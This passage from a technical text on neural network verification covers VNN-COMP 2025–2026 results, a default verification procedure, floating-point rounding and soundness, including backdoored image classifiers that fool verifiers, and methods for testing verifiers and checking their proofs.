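α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above with cuts and, for small networks, mixed-integer programs, won the highest-score award at VNN-COMP (2021). It also won in 2025, when its developers had added Clip-and-Verify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list NeuralSAT second, PyRAT third and CORA fourth among the seven tools that finished. There were 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in the extended one.

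The 2026 competition had 13 ranked tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the regular track:

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
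| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

Vibecheck was a new verifier that combines zonotopes, star sets, adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programs and branch and bound on a GPU. Its two developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months. NeuralSAT found more proofs than PyRAT but also had 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, while PyRAT had none.

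SuperSimple is a useful baseline because it searches for counterexamples, runs CROWN and then α-CROWN, and never splits. It found most of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but only about a quarter as many proofs. It ran without a GPU, which probably explains part of the difference. Some benchmarks show where splitting matters and how the zonotope tools performed. Each entry gives proofs plus counterexamples, and a dash means the tool settled nothing.

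| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | CORA | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 137 + 47 | 54 + 38 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 12 | 6 + 6 | 5 + 6 | 5 + 6 | 0 + 6 |
| Aircraft maintenance | 62 | 45 + 17 | 45 + 17 | 45 + 0 | – |
| Image generation | 21 | 8 + 12 | 8 + 11 | 0 + 7 | – |
| Small image classifiers | 180 | 25 + 127 | 24 + 126 | 21 + 119 | 21 + 126 |
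| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 + 33 | 88 + 31 | – | 0 + 33 |
| Classifiers with certified training | 60 | 27 + 11 | 6 + 10 | – | 0 + 11 |

On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, zonotopes with input splitting do as well as any other method. On the small image classifiers, α-CROWN without splitting proves 21 of the 25 properties that any tool here could prove, so splitting adds little. On the CIFAR-100 networks, which have 17 or more convolutional layers, PyRAT proved about two thirds as many properties as α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple proved none, which is less surprising given that the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had removed every instance that CROWN proves. CORA's total is low partly because it entered only about half of the benchmarks. PyRAT came third in the extended track too, where some properties relate several inputs or networks. Its developers credit zonotopes that track these relations.

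The last row of the table comes from a larger experiment described by Ladner and colleagues, in which α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 properties for each of six robustly trained image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. About 5% of the 60,000 attempts timed out, including 14% of those on the worst network, so even the winning tool needs a time limit.

### A procedure

The following order is a reasonable default for a ReLU network. It starts with the methods that take the least time.

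1. Search for a counterexample with a gradient attack. More than a third of the instances that α,β-CROWN settled in 2026 had one, and no bound can prove a false property.
2. Compute one bound by back-substitution, or with DeepZ if the network has few inputs. If it is negative, adjust the slopes until the bound levels off.
3. If it levels off below zero, more steps will not help. Use the symptoms below to choose a refinement.

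| Symptom | Refinement |
|---|---|
| About ten inputs or fewer | Split the input box, and discard inputs that the current bound already proves safe |
| The input region is not a box | Optimise the final linear bound over the exact region |
| Ranges in late layers are much wider than the values seen on sampled inputs | Tighten the intermediate bounds before splitting |
| Few unstable neurons, or a bound just below zero | Split on ReLUs, with β multipliers |
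| Splits barely help, and many neurons in one layer each add a little to the error | Input cuts, joint constraints, or ZonoDual's blocks |
| An l2 perturbation | SDP-CROWN or multi-norm zonotopes |
| A small network and no GPU | A mixed-integer program |

4. After a few levels of splits, estimate the remaining work. If the worst bound is g below zero and each level raises it by about s, the tree needs roughly g/s more levels and up to 2^(g/s) cases. With g = 1 and s = 0.05, that is about a million cases, which a GPU can handle. With s = 0.02 it is about 10^15, and a tighter bound is the only hope. One level is too few to judge by: in the running network, the first split leaves the worst bound at -0.5 and the second finishes the proof.
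5. Stop when every case has a positive bound, when a counterexample turns up, or when the estimate exceeds the time available even with the tighter bounds. In the last case the verifier should return "unknown". The user can then try a smaller ε or retrain the network with certified training.

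## Checking that a computed bound is sound

Weak duality guarantees a valid bound for every choice of multipliers, and a sound transformer encloses every value that a layer can produce. Both guarantees assume exact arithmetic and correct code, but a real program rounds its numbers and may contain mistakes. Copying several of the published formulas above as printed, for instance, would make a verifier unsound. Even a bound that is correct for the network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the network in use, because that network rounds too.

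### Rounding error

A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits. From 2^53 upwards, neighbouring numbers are at least 2 apart, so 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show what this does to a short sum. A computer gets

(2^53 + 1) - 2^53 = 2^53 - 2^53 = 0,
(2^53 - 2^53) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1.

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the precision as well as the order of the additions. Single precision has 24 significant binary digits, so computing 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 from left to right gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

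Rounding errors, though usually tiny, can decide whether a proof succeeds. Some certifiers use a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much a network's margin can change per unit change in the input. If the margin at an input is larger than the constant times ε, the prediction cannot change within distance ε of that input. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes how an earlier certifier fails on a network with outputs tx and -tx, where t is a tiny weight. The prediction changes at x = 0, but the certifier rounds the constant to 0 and certifies every input for every ε. A safe value for the constant is about 7.3 × 10^-12.

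### Rounding outwards

The standard remedy is to compute an interval at each step, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up. For the first sum above, the first step gives [2^53, 2^53 + 2] and the second gives [0, 2], which contains the exact answer, 1.

Singh and colleagues account for floating-point rounding in DeepZ by storing every entry of the centre and the generators as an interval. They also add error terms to allow for different orders of addition. For example, if l = -2 and u = 1, the slope λ is 1/3, which has no exact binary form, so DeepZ stores an interval around it. Lemesle and colleagues follow the same principle in PyRAT, where every operation returns a range that contains the exact result.

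PyRAT's sound mode runs only on a CPU, and users can turn it off for a faster analysis. At VNN-COMP, PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, so some of its 2026 results may lack this guarantee. Sound rounding does not have to be slow. In the tests described earlier, DeepZ accounted for rounding and was still faster than Fast-Lin, which does not.

However, it can greatly reduce precision. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that encloses rounding errors, on five image classifiers. The table gives the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and GPUPoly certifies. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

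| Classifier | Double precision | Single precision |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.00% |

Enclosing the rounding errors did not invalidate any certificates in double precision. But each multiplication adds a larger error in single precision, and these errors build up through the layers until the bounds are useless.

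### The network that actually runs

The two columns also describe different networks, because the same weights give slightly different outputs in each precision. Szász and colleagues distinguish the theoretical network, which computes with real numbers, from the deployed one, whose output depends on the precision, the hardware, the software library and the order of additions, which can vary between runs. A verifier that fully accounts for its own rounding errors may still prove a property only of the theoretical network.

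Researchers hid backdoors in an MNIST classifier to show that floating-point precision and the order of additions can change its predictions. One hidden neuron computes a sum like 2^24 + 1 - 2^24, and its output decides whether a backdoor changes the predictions. One version of the network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another did the reverse. Three other versions are sensitive to the order of additions. With PyTorch on a GPU, one of these classified 98.11% of the images correctly when it received them in batches of ten and 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

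Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed if it certified none of them. All ten, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order backdoors. All ten caught the easiest order backdoor. Four caught the middle one, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck.

The hardest backdoor shows that outward rounding is not enough if the hardware adds terms in a different order from the verifier. Its neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 2^53 and subtracts it again. In that order, every step is exact, so interval arithmetic returns [512, 512]. But if the hardware starts with 2^53, each 1 is lost to rounding as it is added, and the result is 0. None of the eight environments tested used an order that triggered this backdoor, so the danger remains theoretical in this case.

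If the deployed network always uses the same known order of operations and precision, interval arithmetic that follows them exactly encloses its output. Szász and colleagues prove that this is not guaranteed when the order is unknown or varies. They suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard, and they do not offer a verifier that solves the problem.

Besides these networks, which were built to deceive, Murray examined ordinary ones with a certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code comes with a formal proof. On three normally trained classifiers, a search among the certified test images found no false certificates at the usual perturbation sizes. False certificates existed at other inputs, but only for perturbations between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6.

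Murray then added 10^6 to the bias of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and chose output biases to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But near 10^6, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes many of the small differences that decide the class. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the certificate was false: Murray found a permitted change to the image that altered the prediction. Similar bias changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss some false certificates.

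Murray separately bounds how far rounding can move the network's outputs anywhere in the input region. The same idea works with any verifier. If f is at least L in real arithmetic and rounding changes the output by at most D, the deployed network's output is at least L - D. Murray's certifier rejected all the false certificates. On the original MNIST network, the share of images both certified and correctly classified fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though using measurements from a double-precision run of the network raised it to 27.52%. The method assumes standard rounding rules, which some software does not follow.

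### Mistakes that invalidate a dual bound

Poor multipliers only loosen a dual bound. Mistakes in the minima, the sets or the signs can make it invalid.

In ZonoDual's MIP phase, the solver keeps track of two numbers for each block: the value of the best solution found so far and a proved lower bound on the minimum. The best solution is just one point in the set, so its value is at or above the minimum. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The rest of the network contributes 3.6, and the solver reaches its time limit on the last block:

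| Number used for the block | Block | Rest of the network | Reported bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best solution found | -3.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Proved lower bound | -4.0 | 3.6 | -0.4 |

Although the first row looks like a proof, it would prove nothing if the block's true minimum were -3.8, because the dual value would then be -0.2.

The verifier should use the proved bound even when the solver reports the problem as solved, because solvers usually stop once the best value found is close enough to the proved bound. The proved bound can also be slightly wrong, since solvers round and allow small violations of the constraints. For a linear program, the verifier can fix this by recomputing the dual bound from the solver's multipliers with careful rounding. Szász and colleagues also tested an older backdoor that exploits numerical errors inside verifiers. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which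 all rely on optimisation, missed it, while DeepZ and DeepPoly detected it.

Multipliers on inequalities must not be negative. Suppose we minimise y over [-1, 1] subject to y ≤ 0. The minimum is -1, and the dual bound with multiplier ν is -|1 + ν|. At ν = -1 this gives 0, which is higher than the true minimum. A gradient step can make a multiplier negative, so the program must reset it to zero before evaluating the bound.

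Intermediate bounds must contain every reachable value. A program can break this rule by reusing old sets after the input region changes. Suppose it has stored the diamond for the running network, and a user then enlarges the input square to [-1.5, 1.5] in each direction. At (1.5, 1.5) the network outputs 2.5 - 3 = -0.5, so the property is now false. But at ρ = (0, 0) the problem over x contributes zero regardless of the square's size, and the old diamond still gives a bound of 0.5, so the program would report the property as proved.

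In branch and bound, a case can reuse the sets computed for the larger case it came from, but not those computed for its sibling. Multipliers are safer to reuse, because any valid multipliers for constraints that both cases share give a sound bound, as long as the program recomputes the minima.

### Testing a verifier

The following tests catch most of these mistakes:

1. Sample inputs, including corners of the region, and check that every layer's values lie in the computed set. With DeepZ we can test the whole zonotope without a solver. The input determines the first noise symbols, and each unstable neuron determines its own through

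   ε_new = (ReLU(z) - λz - μ)/μ,

   which must lie in [-1, 1]. In the running network, the input (1, 1) gives ε3 = 1 and ε4 = -1, as it should. If the program leaves out the shift μ, as in the misprinted formula, it needs ε3 = (2 - 1)/0.5 = 2, so this one sample reveals the mistake.
2. Attack the network by searching for the lowest output, and compare the result with the bound L. Any output clearly below L proves that the bound is wrong. This works even if L is negative, so properties that the verifier failed to prove are useful tests too.
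3. Recompute the dual bound at the final multipliers in higher precision. Every floating-point number is exactly a fraction, so a program can also evaluate the formula without rounding. The two results should differ only by a small rounding error.
4. Generate many small random networks and compare each bound with the exact minimum. With a few neurons, a program can find the minimum by solving a linear program for each combination of signs. The tests should include awkward cases, such as a range that ends exactly at zero, parallel generators, and zonotopes that barely contain or barely miss the origin.

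Ladner and colleagues describe a tool called ACT that performs a check like the first one, comparing sampled runs with its computed bounds.

Passing these tests does not prove that the bounds are sound, because the tests cover finitely many inputs and networks, and errors can be rare. Murray's search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates on the altered MNIST network. The same search on 100 of those images, chosen at random, would find no error about 78% of the time. Attacks can also miss counterexamples. SobolBox, another tool at VNN-COMP 2026, reports some properties as proved when its search finds no violation, which its developer calls unsound. The organisers counted two of its answers on the image generation benchmark as incorrect.

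### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP

At VNN-COMP, one wrong answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones. On ACAS Xu, ACT settled 95.7% of the instances, but three penalties reduced its score to 71.5 out of 100.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. A false proof can therefore escape notice if no tool finds a counterexample.

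Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, since an input just outside the region may be misclassified even if every input inside it is safe. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output missed the specification by at most 10^-4, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise tools that claimed a proof.

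Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. SAT ReLU encodes 100 random logical formulas as networks, half with a solution and half without, so the answers are known. SoundnessBench includes properties with counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary attacks. The organisers say they will explore using known answers as ground truth in future competitions.

In the regular track, eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each, nnenum had 58, and Agate had 955. Agate's developer blames part of its poor result on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so a high count does not necessarily mean that a tool's bounds are unsound.

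### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists needs other evidence. One option is to prove the verifier's code correct, though *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature verifier. Another is for the verifier to output a proof that a much smaller program can check.

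Dual bounds suit this approach because the multipliers are most of the proof. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a checker that uses exact fractions. It tests that the multipliers are nonnegative, multiplies them by the constraints, and compares the result with the claimed bound. The checker's running time grows in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions. The checker does not rely on the solver's arithmetic, so the solver's tolerances do not matter. For branch and bound, the proof must also show that the cases cover the whole input region.

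*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) shows that proving a case impossible in d dimensions requires at most d + 1 constraints. In the running network, for example, three constraints were enough to rule out a counterexample with both neurons inactive, so the proof of that case consists of the three multipliers 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

The exact solver Marabou already produces proofs, but its built-in proof checker uses floating-point arithmetic and can make its own rounding errors. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a separate checker for these proofs, written in Imandra, and explains that functional languages like Imandra make it possible to compute precisely and to prove the checker itself sound.

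Full proofs can be very large because the verifier derives many facts that turn out to be unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing these facts. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.
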